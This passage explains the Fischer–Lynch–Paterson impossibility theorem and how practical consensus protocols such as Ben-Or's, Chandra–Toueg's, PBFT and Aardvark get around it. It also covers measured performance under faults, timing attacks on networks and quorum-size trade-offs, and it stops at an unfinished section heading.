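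Computer scientists call the result FLP, after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that she first thought of the question as purely theoretical, while Fischer wanted an algorithm for distributed databases. They looked for an algorithm and an impossibility proof at the same time, and found the proof with Paterson in the late summer of 1982. Some leading researchers couldn't quite believe it and went over it several times. The result mattered to database designers because of the transaction commit problem, in which the computers that took part in a transaction must all install its results or all discard them. Designers had been arguing informally that their protocols solved this problem, and the theorem seemed to imply that they were wrong.

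### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns two or more processes under these conditions:

- Each process is deterministic, so its state and the message it receives fix what it does next.
- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but after any finite delay and in any order.
- The processes have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect that another process has crashed.
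- At most one process crashes, without warning, and none lies.

Some of these conditions make consensus easier. For example, a process can send a message to all the others in one indivisible step, so a crash can't leave a broadcast half finished. Fischer and colleagues deliberately made the network and the faults this easy to handle, because a guarantee that is impossible here is also impossible when more can go wrong.

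The impossibility proof also requires very little of the protocol. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1. No two processes may decide differently, 0 and 1 must both be possible outcomes, and at least one process must eventually decide. Aspnes, in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, points out that requiring both outcomes to be possible is much weaker than requiring validity, since it does not connect the decision to the inputs. Any protocol that solved full consensus would also meet these weaker requirements, so the proof rules out full consensus too.

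A run is admissible if at most one process crashes and every message to the processes that don't crash eventually arrives. The theorem is that every protocol that satisfies the first two requirements has an admissible run in which no process ever decides.

### Waiting for a missing vote

Suppose processes A, B and C each have a vote, 0 or 1, and must adopt the majority. Lecture slides from Tulane University describe a protocol in which each process sends its vote to the others, waits until it has all the votes, and takes the majority. This works if no process can crash. But if C's vote hasn't arrived, A and B cannot safely stop waiting, because C may be slow rather than crashed, and may already have received their votes, added its own and decided.

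Suppose instead that each process waits for only one vote besides its own and counts a tie as 1. One crash can no longer block the others, but the processes may disagree. If A, B and C vote 0, 0 and 1, and A and C both receive B's vote first, A decides 0, but C has a tie and decides 1.

A more careful protocol repeats the vote until a decision is safe. Each round has two stages:

1. Each process sends its current preference to the others and waits for one preference besides its own. If the two match, it reports a majority for that value. Otherwise it reports "no majority".
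2. Each process waits for one report besides its own. If both reports name a value, it decides that value. If only one does, it adopts that value as its preference. If neither does, it adopts 1. Then it starts the next round, still taking part if it has decided, and ignores late messages from earlier stages.

This is a three-process version of a protocol by Michael Ben-Or that Aspnes describes, except that these processes adopt 1 where Ben-Or's toss a coin. It is safe. Two reports in the same round cannot name different values, because that would take two votes for 0 and two for 1 from only three processes. If a process decides 0, at least two of the three reports name 0, so every other process sees at least one of them and adopts 0. The repeated vote also tolerates a crash, because the two remaining processes then hear only each other, and if they disagree, they both adopt 1 and decide in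 the next round.

Yet the repeated vote can go on forever with all three processes working. Suppose the preferences are 0, 0 and 1, and messages arrive in this order:

| Process | Preference | First preference to arrive | Its report | First report to arrive | New preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, from B | majority for 0 | "no majority", from B | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1, from C | "no majority" | majority for 0, from A | 0 |
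| C | 1 | 0, from B | "no majority" | "no majority", from B | 1 |

The preferences are 0, 0 and 1 again, so the same thing can happen in every later round. No message has to be very late, because each one that fails to count arrives just after the recipient has moved on. The protocol could be repaired, perhaps with a better default, but the theorem implies that every repaired version has some other order of messages that prevents a decision, unless it gives up safety or the ability to survive a crash.

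### Configurations and events

In the proof, a configuration consists of the internal state of every process and all the messages that processes have sent but the network has not delivered. In an event e = (p, m), process p receives message m, updates its state and sends any messages that its program calls for. The message m may be empty, because a process can check for a message and find none. Since the processes are deterministic, configuration C and event e determine the next configuration, written e(C).

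The order of two events at different processes doesn't affect the result. For example, if one message is on its way to process p and another to process q, the system ends up in the same state whichever arrives first. The same is true of two sequences of events, as long as no process takes a step in both.

Now assume, for contradiction, that some protocol always reaches a decision even if one process crashes. A configuration is 0-valent if 0 is the only decision the group can still reach from it, and 1-valent if 1 is. Both kinds are univalent. If the group can still reach either decision, the configuration is bivalent. No process can have decided in a bivalent configuration, because the group could still reach the other decision, which would break agreement. In a univalent configuration the outcome is fixed, even if no process can yet determine it.

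The repeated vote's starting positions include all three kinds. It can only decide 0 if the inputs are 0, 0 and 0, and only 1 if they are 0, 1 and 1. Inputs of 0, 0 and 1 are bivalent, because the decision is 0 if A and B hear from each other first, and 1 if they both hear from C first.

### At least one starting position is bivalent

Suppose every starting position were univalent. Some would be 0-valent and others 1-valent, because both outcomes must be possible. We can get from any set of inputs to any other by changing one process's input at a time, for example 000, 001, 011, 111. If we go from a 0-valent starting position to a 1-valent one this way, at some step the position must change from 0-valent to 1-valent, and the positions before and after that step differ only in the input of one process, p.

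If p crashes before it does anything, the other processes must still decide. They have the same inputs in both positions and never learn p's input, so the same sequence of events is possible from either position and ends in the same decision. This contradicts the assumption that one position leads only to 0 and the other only to 1, so at least one starting position is bivalent.

The wait-for-all protocol has no bivalent start, because it decides by majority, which the inputs alone determine. Inputs 001 lead to 0 and inputs 011 lead to 1, and they differ only in B's input. If B crashes before sending anything, A holds 0 and C holds 1 in both cases, so any decision they reached would be the same in both and would contradict one of those outcomes. The protocol avoids this only by never deciding.

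### Any message can arrive without settling the decision

The main lemma is that no single delivery has to determine the decision. For any bivalent configuration C and any event e = (p, m) that could happen in it, the network can deliver zero or more other messages and then m, so that the resulting configuration is still bivalent.

To prove this, consider all the configurations that the group can reach from C while m is still waiting. The network can delay m for any length of time, so e is possible in each of them. Suppose e always produced a univalent configuration. It would then sometimes produce a 0-valent one. Since C is bivalent, some run from C leads to a 0-valent configuration. If m is still waiting at that point, delivering it gives a 0-valent configuration, because the outcome is already fixed. If m was delivered earlier in the run, the configuration just after its delivery was univalent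 by assumption and led to a 0-valent one, so it was also 0-valent. By the same reasoning, e would sometimes produce a 1-valent configuration.

If we move through the configurations in which m is waiting, one event at a time, we must reach two neighbours, C₀ and C₁ = e′(C₀), such that delivering m in C₀ gives a 0-valent configuration D₀ and delivering it in C₁ gives a 1-valent configuration D₁ (or the same with 0 and 1 swapped). So which value can be decided depends on whether e′ happens before m is delivered.

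Suppose first that e′ happens at a process other than p. Then e and e′ give the same result in either order, so D₁ = e(e′(C₀)) = e′(e(C₀)) = e′(D₀). A single step would therefore lead from the 0-valent configuration D₀ to the 1-valent configuration D₁, which is impossible.

So e′ must also happen at p. If p receives m first, the group will decide 0, and if it receives the message of e′ and then m, the group will decide 1. Suppose p falls silent in C₀, before either event. The other processes must still be able to decide, since p may have crashed. Let σ be a sequence of events, none of them at p, after which some process has decided, and let A = σ(C₀) be the resulting configuration.

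But p may only have been slow. Since σ involves no step by p, applying it before or after the events at p gives the same result. If p now receives m, the result is e(A) = σ(D₀), which is 0-valent. If p instead receives the message of e′ and then m, the result is e(e′(A)) = σ(D₁), which is 1-valent. Both outcomes are therefore still possible from A, which contradicts the fact that a process has already decided there and proves the lemma.

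In Lynch's summary, the decision depends on the order in which two messages reach a single process. If that process fails, the others can't find out which message arrived first, so they can't decide differently for each order.

### A fair run that never decides

Fischer and colleagues build an endless run in which every message arrives but no decision is reached. Delivering no messages would also prevent a decision, but it would break the assumption that every message arrives.

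The run starts in a bivalent configuration, with the processes in a queue. Each stage takes the process at the front and its oldest undelivered message, or an empty message if there is none. By the lemma, some sequence of events ends with this delivery and leaves the configuration bivalent. The stage carries out that sequence and moves the process to the back of the queue, and then the next stage begins. Every process gets infinitely many turns and receives every message sent to it, so the run is admissible. But each stage ends in a bivalent configuration, so no process ever decides.

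The proof is short enough to check by hand, but informal reasoning has misled people in this field before. Gafni and Losa (2023) report in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* that Bisping and colleagues used a computer proof assistant to check a later version of the proof by Hagen Völzer.

### The window of vulnerability

Although the theorem is about crashes, no process crashes in the endless run, as Constable (2011) points out in *Effectively Nonblocking Consensus Procedures Can Execute Forever*. The possibility of a crash matters because the protocol must be able to decide without any one of its members. The proof uses this ability twice, first when p crashes at the start and again when p falls silent in C₀. The wait-for-all protocol lacks this ability, so it always decides if no process crashes.

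Constable derives a corollary that he credits to Robbert van Renesse. If a consensus protocol always decides when nobody fails, it can reach a state in which one crash blocks it for good. So under the theorem's assumptions, a protocol that guarantees agreement either has such states, like the wait-for-all protocol, or can run forever without deciding even when nobody crashes, like the repeated vote.

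Fischer and colleagues had noticed that the asynchronous commit protocols of their day all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the delay or absence of one process can make the whole protocol wait indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every such protocol has one. The best-known case is Two-Phase Commit, in which each participant tells a coordinator whether it can commit and the coordinator announces the result. Gray and Lamport point out in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* that this protocol blocks if the coordinator fails. A participant that has voted to commit can't safely commit or abort by itself, because the coordinator may have told another participant the opposite.

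The window can involve different processes at different times. Gafni and Losa prove the theorem in a system that seems much more orderly, with regular rounds and no crashes, where one process per round may fail to deliver some or all of its messages. They construct an endless run in which the decision always depends on one process. The group will decide one way if that process stays silent from then on, and the other way if all messages get through. An adversary can keep the group undecided by choosing which messages to drop and switching to another process when necessary.

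They also show that, with more than two processes, consensus is possible in this system if and only if it is possible in the original one. So the theorem still applies when processes work in regular rounds, if a different process can drop out each time. But a protocol by Santoro and Widmayer solves consensus among n processes if even one of the n − 1 messages sent by the affected process gets through in every round.

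### How likely is an endless run?

The proof shows that an endless run exists, but not that it is likely. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* notes that designers can make the chance of such a run arbitrarily small.

Suppose the preferences in the repeated vote are 0, 0 and 1, and that in each stage every process is equally likely to hear first from either colleague, independently of the others. Then the chance that the round ends with two 0s and a 1 again is 1/4. In every other case, the processes decide within two more rounds. The chance that ten rounds in a row end with two 0s and a 1 is (1/4)¹⁰, which is less than one in a million, and the chance that the voting never ends is zero.

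Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model*, extend this reasoning to groups with lying members. Delays are still unbounded in their model, but a random draw decides which sender's next message reaches which receiver. The draw is over senders and receivers rather than individual messages because a Byzantine process could otherwise bias the order by flooding the network. They give a deterministic protocol for 3f + 1 processes that never violates agreement or validity and decides with probability 1, since every round has some chance of a favourable message order. They also know of asynchronous protocols that have run without their coin tosses on real wide-area networks for long periods and not lost liveness. This suggests that message orders that prevent a decision are rare when nobody is trying to cause them.

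An attacker who controls the network can cause endless runs, in which the protocol never decides. Aspnes cautions that the assumption of random delivery may not be justified in practice. Fischer and colleagues' proof doesn't give an attacker a way to choose which message to deliver next, because recognising a bivalent configuration, from which either decision is still possible, can require knowing every possible future. But if the protocol comes with a constructive proof that it can't block, that proof contains a method for finding a path to a decision from any state. Constable uses this method to compute an endless run step by step, and concludes that one could in principle build an "undefeatable attacker" against a protocol because it is provably correct. So a designer can reasonably ignore endless runs that need a very unlikely series of accidents, but should not assume that endless runs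 are as rare when somebody wants the protocol to stall.

### Which assumptions matter

An endless run produces no wrong decision, because no process decides. A designer can therefore keep safety despite the theorem. The wait-for-all protocol and the repeated vote both preserve agreement however badly the network behaves. Under these assumptions, though, the designer can't also guarantee termination.

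Fischer and colleagues concluded that solving consensus in practice required more realistic assumptions about timing or less strict requirements, such as termination with probability 1. Their proof no longer applies if the processes can use suitable time limits, toss coins, or rely on a mechanism that reports crashes, and working protocols use all three. The proof concerns a group whose members must reach the same decision, which is a different case from a single agent collecting approvals.

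Another way around the impossibility is to let processes that start with numbers end up with values that are close to each other rather than identical. Lamport and colleagues had shown that this relaxation doesn't help three generals with one traitor. However, Lynch and her collaborators found a protocol for approximate agreement that is guaranteed to finish in an asynchronous system, even with Byzantine faults. The processes' values move closer together in each round.

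The difficulty therefore seems to be that nothing connects one outcome to another. *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (2026) supports this by deriving the FLP theorem from a more general one. The general theorem covers, roughly, problems whose permitted outcomes fall into disconnected groups, and it holds whatever medium the processes use to communicate.

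### Processes that are dead from the start

The timing of the crash matters too. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches a decision if more than half of the processes are alive at the start and none of those crash later. The processes don't need to know in advance which of them are dead.

Let N be the number of processes and L the smallest whole number greater than N/2. The protocol has two stages. In the first, each process announces itself to all the others and waits until it has heard from L − 1 of them. In the second, it broadcasts its input and the list of processes it heard from. It then waits for the same information from every process on its list, every process on those processes' lists, and so on, until it has heard from all the processes it knows about, which are called its ancestors.

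For example, let N = 5, so that L = 3, and suppose E is dead. A hears first from B and C, B from A and C, C from A and B, and D from A and B. D learns about C from A's list, so it waits for C's message as well. All four living processes can now work out that A, B and C heard only from each other. Fischer and colleagues call such a group an initial clique, meaning that its members are all ancestors of one another and have no ancestors outside the group. Every living process applies the same rule, such as majority, to the inputs of A, B and C, leaving out D's, so they all reach the same decision.

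There is always exactly one initial clique. Each member heard from L − 1 other processes, which must also be members, so the clique contains at least L processes. Two separate cliques of that size would require more than N processes.

The waiting ends because a process waits for a specific process only if some process has already heard from it. That process was alive at the start and is assumed to stay alive, so its messages will arrive. If C crashed after announcing itself but before sending its list, A, B and D would wait for it forever, and the protocol would again have a window of vulnerability.

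The protocol also needs a strict majority of processes to be alive. Aspnes, in *Impossibility of asynchronous agreement*, explains why an asynchronous group can't tolerate the loss of half its members. Suppose four processes are split into two pairs, one with input 0 and the other with input 1, and all messages between the pairs are delayed. Each pair must eventually decide alone because the other might be dead, so the two pairs decide on different values.

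## How do working protocols reach decisions despite that result?

Designers get around the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson in three ways. They assume that message delays will eventually stay within some bound, let the processes make random choices, or give them a mechanism that reports crashes, even if it is sometimes wrong. As long as at most f members are faulty, the usual protocols of all three kinds stay safe however late messages arrive. Only termination depends on the extra assumption or, in randomized protocols, on chance.

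### Waiting for the network to settle

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* rejects the simplest repair, which is to pick a generous time limit and treat any process that exceeds it as faulty. If the limit is too short, all the processes may soon count as faulty, and the definition of consensus places no conditions on what faulty processes decide.

Their 1988 paper instead covers two kinds of partially synchronous network. In one, the limit on message delays, Δ, is unknown. In the other, the limit holds only from an unknown moment, which they call the global stabilisation time. Before that moment, messages may arrive late or not at all.

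A protocol that solves consensus in any network that eventually settles is also safe in one that never does. Suppose two honest members decided differently in a network that never settled. They did so at some finite moment, and the run up to that moment could equally have occurred in a network that settled the next day. The protocol would then fail in a network that settles, contradicting the assumption. This argument works because a safety violation happens at an identifiable point. It doesn't work for termination, so Dwork and colleagues require a decision only if the delay bound Δ eventually holds.

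Δ doesn't have to hold forever, either. Each of their protocols has an upper limit on the time it needs to decide after the network settles, so Δ only has to hold for that long.

Partial synchrony requires a larger group. A synchronous group can tolerate any number of crashes, but a partially synchronous one needs at least 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashes. To tolerate f Byzantine faults, it needs at least 3f + 1, with or without signatures.

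### Tossing a coin

In the repeated vote among processes A, B and C, a process that held two reports of "no majority" adopted the value 1, so an unlucky order of messages could restore the preferences 0, 0 and 1 in every round. In Ben-Or's original 1983 protocol, such a process tosses a coin instead. With the same unlucky order, a round now goes as follows.

| Process | Preference | Its own report | First report to arrive | New preference |
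|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | majority for 0 | "no majority", from B | 0 |
| B | 0 | "no majority" | majority for 0, from A | 0 |
| C | 1 | "no majority" | "no majority", from B | 0 or 1, by coin toss |

If C's coin shows 0, all three processes prefer 0 and will decide it in the next round, whatever order the messages arrive in. If it shows 1, they are back where they started. The coin could show 1 every time, so an endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero.

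Other message orders can make two or three processes toss coins. If two toss, both coins match the third process's value with probability 1/4. If all three toss, the coins all match each other with the same probability. So the preferences become equal with probability at least 1/4 in each round, and the chance that they still differ after 20 rounds is at most (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%. This assumes that the order of messages doesn't depend on the coins. An attacker who sees one process's coin before choosing what another process receives can make the preferences less likely to become equal.

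Separate coins work badly in large groups. If 20 processes each toss a coin, the coins all match only once in 524,288 rounds on average. Michael Rabin's solution was a common coin, a single random result that all the processes see. If no process has adopted a reported value, they all adopt the coin's value and agree at once. If some have, the coin matches their value with probability 1/2, however large the group is. The result has to stay secret until the reports are fixed, or an attacker could arrange for the reports to contradict it. Gabriel Bracha added a broadcast step that stops a faulty process from sending different messages to different processes. His protocol tolerates Byzantine faults in fewer than a third of the group.

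What a designer gives up by tossing coins is any fixed limit on the number of rounds.

### Suspecting without knowing

Harvard's course notes *Failure detectors* treat coins and failure detectors as two kinds of "oracle", meaning a source of information other than the messages between servers. In Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, the detector gives each process a list of the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong, two processes may have different lists, and a process may drop a suspicion that turns out to be mistaken.

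Chandra and Toueg asked how accurate the lists must be for consensus. The weakest detector they consider has two properties:

- Completeness: from some time on, at least one working process permanently suspects each process that has crashed.
- Accuracy: from some time on, there is at least one working process that no working process suspects.

This allows infinitely many mistakes, since the detector may keep adding every other working process to the lists and removing it again. Such a detector is still enough for consensus if a majority of the processes don't crash. A process that needs a message from the current leader waits until either the message arrives or its detector suspects the leader. Because the processes can share their suspicions, completeness ensures that no process waits forever for a crashed leader. Accuracy ensures that the group will eventually have a leader that the others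 don't abandon. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg proved in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus* that any detector that makes consensus possible provides at least as much information about crashes as this one.

In practice, a detector is mostly a set of timeouts. Each process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If process p hears nothing from q for, say, five seconds, p suspects q. If q's message then arrives, p stops suspecting q and allows it more time in future. In a truly asynchronous system, p can keep making this mistake forever. No better method would help, because a detector guaranteed to work would solve consensus, which the theorem rules out. The protocol still depends on an assumption about timing, but only inside the detector, so a designer can prove the rest of the protocol correct without mentioning seconds.

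If the detector never becomes accurate, the processes may never decide, but Chandra and Toueg's protocols ensure that they won't decide on different values. Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, an earlier system that forced a wrongly suspected process to crash. The crash made the suspicion true, but the system lost a working member.

These detectors cover only crashes. A Byzantine process could report on time that it is alive while doing no work, so a group that may contain one needs to check whether its leader is making progress.

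### One request through PBFT

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol, known as PBFT, that reaches decisions despite that result. It is meant for services, such as a file system, that run as identical copies, or replicas, on several machines. The replicas start in the same state and are deterministic, so they stay identical if they execute the same requests in the same order. They therefore have to agree on the order.

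A small system might have four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, of which one may be faulty. They work in numbered periods called views, each with one leader. Replica 0 leads view 0, replica 1 leads view 1, and so on, until replica 0 leads again in view 4. In this example, a client wants to delete a file, and replica 3 has silently failed.

1. Request: the client signs its request, adds a timestamp so that no replica executes it twice, and sends it to replica 0.
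2. Pre-prepare: replica 0 gives the request the next free number, say 57, and proposes this to the other replicas. A replica accepts the proposal only if it hasn't already accepted a different request as number 57 in this view.
3. Prepare: replicas 1 and 2 tell all the others that they have accepted the proposal. A replica regards the request as prepared once it has the leader's proposal and two matching prepare messages, one of which may be its own.
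4. Commit: each replica that has prepared the request tells all the others so. When a replica has three matching commit messages, including its own, and has executed all requests up to number 56, it deletes the file.
5. Reply: each replica sends its result directly to the client, which accepts a result as soon as two replicas have sent the same one.

The prepare phase protects safety against a leader that equivocates. Suppose replica 0 proposed one request as number 57 to replica 1 and a different request under the same number to replica 2. Each request would need the support of three of the four replicas to become prepared. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those must be honest. An honest replica doesn't support two requests for the same number, so the two requests can't both become prepared.

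The commit phase protects safety when the leader changes. Without it, replicas would execute requests as soon as they had prepared them. If all four replicas worked but replica 2's messages were slow, replica 2 might prepare and execute the deletion before any other replica had prepared it. If the others then changed leaders, none of them could show that number 57 was taken, and the new leader might give that number to another request. Replica 2 would no longer match the rest. In PBFT, replica 2 executes the deletion only after three replicas report that they have prepared it. At least two of these are honest, and a new leader has to hear from three replicas before it can start, so it hears from at least one honest replica that can show number 57 is taken.

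The client's rule also protects safety. At most f replicas are faulty, so at least one of any f + 1 matching replies (two here) comes from an honest replica, and honest replicas execute only committed requests. The client doesn't need to know which replica is honest. Castro and Liskov also describe a faster variant in which replicas execute a request tentatively once they have prepared it. The client must then collect three matching replies instead of two, and a replica undoes the tentative execution if a new leader replaces the request.

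Liveness requires that no step wait for all four replicas. Each step here needs answers from only three, so replica 3's silence doesn't delay the deletion.

### When the leader is silent

Now suppose replica 3 works and replica 0, the leader, is silent. The client gets no reply, so after a while it sends the request to all the replicas. They pass it to the leader, and each starts a timer. If a replica's timer runs out before the replica has executed the request, it stops taking part in view 0 and sends the others a view-change message for view 1.

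This message lists the requests that the replica has prepared, with signed messages proving that it prepared them. Replica 1, the next leader, collects view-change messages from three replicas, including itself, and forwards them to everyone. It must propose each listed request again under the request's old number. If no request is listed for a number in between, it proposes one that does nothing. The other replicas use the same messages to work out what the new leader should propose, so a dishonest leader can't leave out a listed request unnoticed. Then the client's deletion goes through the three phases in view 1.

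The timer provides liveness, and the signed evidence keeps the change of leader safe, so a timer that runs out too early only wastes time. Castro and Liskov point out that early timeouts could do more harm in Rampart and SecureRing, two earlier systems that relied on timing for safety. An attacker could delay the messages of honest replicas until the group expelled them as faulty, and delaying messages is generally easier than breaking into a replica.

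A fixed time limit might be too short for every leader, so PBFT doubles the limit with each successive failed view change. After a replica receives three view-change messages for view 1, it allows the new leader some time T. If the leader doesn't get a new request executed in that time, the replica moves to view 2 and allows the next leader 2T, then the one after that 4T, and so on. If T is one second and the network is so slow that a leader needs ten, the limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are too short, but 16 seconds is enough.

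To stay in the same view as the others, a replica also joins a request for a later view when it sees f + 1 others, here two, asking for one, even if its own timer is still running. A single faulty replica can't cause a change of leader just by asking for one, because at least two replicas must ask. It can cause one by being a bad leader, but it can't lead twice in a row because leadership rotates.

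Together these rules guarantee that clients eventually get their replies, unless message delays keep growing faster than the time limits. Castro and Liskov consider such growth unlikely in a real system. They explain that they need some such condition because PBFT would otherwise solve consensus in an asynchronous system if it guaranteed both safety and liveness.

Castro and Liskov tested PBFT with a replicated file system that, when nothing went wrong, was only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas. Their software did not yet include view changes, the part of the protocol that provides liveness when a leader fails. They argued that this omission didn't affect the measurements, and they had proved the complete protocol correct on paper.

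### One slow leader or one bad client

Ten years later, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, measured what happens when something does go wrong. They took the code of PBFT and three of its successors from the developers, ran it on a cluster of machines with one-gigabit connections, mostly configured to tolerate one faulty replica, and then made a client or a replica misbehave. They also built their own protocol, Aardvark, which has the same basic structure as PBFT. This is how many requests per second the two systems executed:

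| Condition | PBFT | Aardvark |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 61,710 | 38,667 |
| One client sends requests with bad authentication | 0 | 38,667 |
| The leader delays its proposals by 1 ms | 5,041 | 38,542 |
| The leader delays its proposals by 10 ms | 4,853 | 37,340 |
| The leader delays its proposals by 100 ms | 1,097 | 37,903 |
| One client floods the replicas with large messages | crash | 7,873 |

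The bad client exploits Castro and Liskov's use of message authentication codes instead of signatures for most messages. They chose the codes for speed, because in 1999 making a signature took 43 milliseconds on the hardware they considered, while making a code took about 10 microseconds. A sender computes each code with a secret key that it shares with one receiver, so a client has to attach a separate code for each replica. A bad client can attach a valid code for the leader and invalid ones for the rest. The leader then proposes a request that no other replica can verify.

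Under the protocol, the replicas should respond by changing leaders, and other clients' requests can then go through until the bad client misbehaves again. In the experiment, the replicas kept changing leaders, and Clement and colleagues never saw the run finish. They say the code differed from the design because the steps for such cases are complex, hard to implement and easy to overlook. They also attribute the crash under flooding to the software, not the protocol.

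The slow leader is different because the software followed the protocol. A leader that delays each proposal by a tenth of a second is never slow enough for the timers to run out, so it stays in charge while the system loses 98% of its speed. A leader can also slow down a single client. In another test, the leader proposed one client's requests only after receiving them nine times. That client got 1.25 requests per second through, while the others averaged 1,446.

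A faulty replica can slow PBFT even if it isn't the leader. In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*, a set of slides on this work, Clement, Marchetti and colleagues give a throughput of about 250 requests per second for that case. In Q/U, one of the successors, throughput fell to zero without any faults when 20 honest clients sent conflicting requests.

Clement and colleagues accept that these systems can survive Byzantine faults without losing safety. A slow leader doesn't violate liveness either, since liveness only requires that each request is executed eventually. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) also write in *Prime* that a protocol can be correct in the traditional sense and still be of little use under attack, because faulty members can make it extremely slow. They conclude that designers need to guarantee performance as well as safety and liveness.

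Aardvark shows that much of this is avoidable. Its clients sign their requests, so all honest replicas agree on whether each one is authentic. Each replica has a separate network connection to every other replica and another for clients, so a flood of messages on one connection can't block the rest. Most importantly, the replicas measure how many requests the leader processes and replace it if it falls below a minimum, which they slowly raise. To stay in charge for long, a faulty leader has to deliver 95% of the speed expected of an honest one. Honest leaders are eventually replaced too, but this reduces speed only slightly. Aardvark's top speed was 38,667 requests per second with the regular leader changes and 39,771 without them.

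Aardvark's top speed is 37% below PBFT's. For many services this hardly matters, because executing the requests takes much longer than agreeing on their order. Clement and colleagues calculate that if each request takes 100 microseconds to execute, a protocol with twice PBFT's overhead would reduce the whole system's speed by only about 12%.

### No protocol is best under every fault

In *BFTBrain*, Wu, Loo and colleagues (2024) implemented six protocols in a common framework so that programming differences would not distort the comparison. They measured throughput with silent replicas and slow leaders, and found that the best-performing protocol varied with the fault and the size of the group.

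| Replicas | Fault | Fastest protocol | Lead over the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | None | Zyzzyva | 34.3% |
| 13 | Four replicas are silent | CheapBFT | 13.1% |
| 13 | Slow leaders delay proposals by 20 ms | HotStuff-2 | 45.4% |
| 13 | Slow leaders delay proposals by 100 ms | Prime | 16.9% |
| 4 | Slow leaders delay proposals by 20 ms | Prime | 71.5% |

Zyzzyva first tries to get answers from all 3f + 1 replicas, and it is fast when they all respond because it saves a phase. When some don't respond, it has to wait for a timer before continuing with fewer, and it drops to the bottom of the ranking. HotStuff-2 changes leaders routinely, so a slow leader doesn't last long, but that leader gets another turn, which happens often in a group of four. Prime has more phases and sends more messages, but its replicas measure how quickly the leader responds, replace a slow one and then keep a good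 one.

Wu and colleagues therefore built a system that switches between the six protocols while it runs. It learns from its own measurements which protocol suits the current conditions, and its throughput under changing conditions was 18% to 119% higher than the fixed protocols'. Faulty replicas can now also interfere by reporting false measurements. The replicas use consensus to agree on the data they learn from, so that all honest replicas learn the same thing and switch together.

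### An attacker who controls the network

All six protocols guarantee liveness only if the network eventually starts delivering messages on time. In 2016, Miller and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls when messages arrive can reduce PBFT's throughput to zero. Duan, Reiter and Zhang cite this result in *BEAT* as a reason to prefer asynchronous protocols.

For example, if replica 3 has crashed, an attacker can prevent the replicas from ever executing a request without forging or destroying any messages. While replica 0, 1 or 2 leads, the attacker delays the leader's proposals until the other replicas' timers run out. In every fourth view, when it is replica 3's turn to lead, the attacker delivers all messages immediately, but replica 3 proposes nothing because it has crashed.

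Because the time limits double, the attacker has to hold back messages for longer each time. Castro and Liskov's guarantee excludes this case, so the attack doesn't refute it. They excluded it because it was unlikely, which is a reasonable judgement about congestion and broken cables but not about an opponent. The doubling also helps the attacker. If the limit starts at one second, it reaches 1,024 seconds after ten failed views. If replica 3's turn to lead comes then, the others wait 17 minutes for a dead leader, even if the attack has already stopped.

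Asynchronous protocols such as BEAT don't depend on timing for liveness, so they have no time limit for an attacker to exploit. They still need a way around the theorem, and usually use randomisation. An attacker can still delay messages but can't control the outcomes of the protocol's random coin flips.

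## How does the number of required votes trade safety against liveness?

With four replicas, PBFT waits for three votes at every step. If it waited for two, the service could keep running after losing two replicas, but two replicas could commit one request while the other two committed a conflicting one. If it waited for all four, a conflict would require every replica to be Byzantine, but a single crash would stop the service. The number of required votes therefore determines how many faults safety and liveness can each survive.

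### Counting the members that two quorums share

A quorum is a set of members large enough for their votes to settle a step, and q is its size. Two quorums of size q contain 2q places between them, but the group has only n members, so at least 2q − n members belong to both. Suppose one quorum votes "yes" and another votes "no" in the same step. Every member that belongs to both has voted both ways, which an honest member never does. Conflicting decisions therefore take at least 2q − n Byzantine members, and the group is safe as long as it has no more than

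t_S = 2q − n − 1.

To make progress, the group needs answers from q members. It can therefore do without

t_L = n − q

members, whether they have crashed or are staying silent on purpose. If we add t_S to twice t_L, q cancels out:

t_S + 2t_L = n − 1.

So choosing q only divides n − 1 between the two guarantees. If both must survive f faults, 3f can be at most n − 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1. For seven members, the choices are as follows.

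| Required votes (q) | Members that two quorums must share | Byzantine members that safety survives (t_S) | Silent members that liveness survives (t_L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Each extra required vote raises t_S by two and lowers t_L by one, because a conflict takes two quorums and progress takes only one. If all seven votes are required, six liars can't cause conflicting decisions, but one silent member stops the group. With q = 3, two quorums may have no members in common, so three honest members could decide "yes" while three other honest members decide "no".

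A bare majority, q = 4, is enough if members only crash, because a crashed member never votes both ways. Some designers have also relied on a bare majority when members may lie. Aura and Clique are programs that let a fixed list of authorised members, called sealers, run an Ethereum blockchain by signing blocks of transactions. Aura's documentation claimed that Aura could tolerate up to 50% malicious sealers. Aura treated a block as final once more than half of the sealers had signed that block or a later one. Ekparinya, Gramoli and Jourjon (2019), in *The Attack of the Clones Against Proof-of-Authority*, showed that a single dishonest sealer could defeat both programs if it could delay messages.

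The attacker copies its sealer's secret key to a second machine. With seven sealers, it delays messages between two groups of three honest sealers and runs one copy of its own sealer in each group. Each group can then gather four of the seven signatures, so the attacker can spend the same coins in both. On test networks, the attack succeeded every time against Aura and in 60% to 100% of attempts against Clique. Ekparinya and colleagues conclude that, to be safe against t Byzantine sealers out of n, a quorum of q sealers must satisfy q > (n + t)/2, or equivalently 2q − n > t. Their proposed fixes restore safety but limit liveness.

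### No other protocol can beat the count

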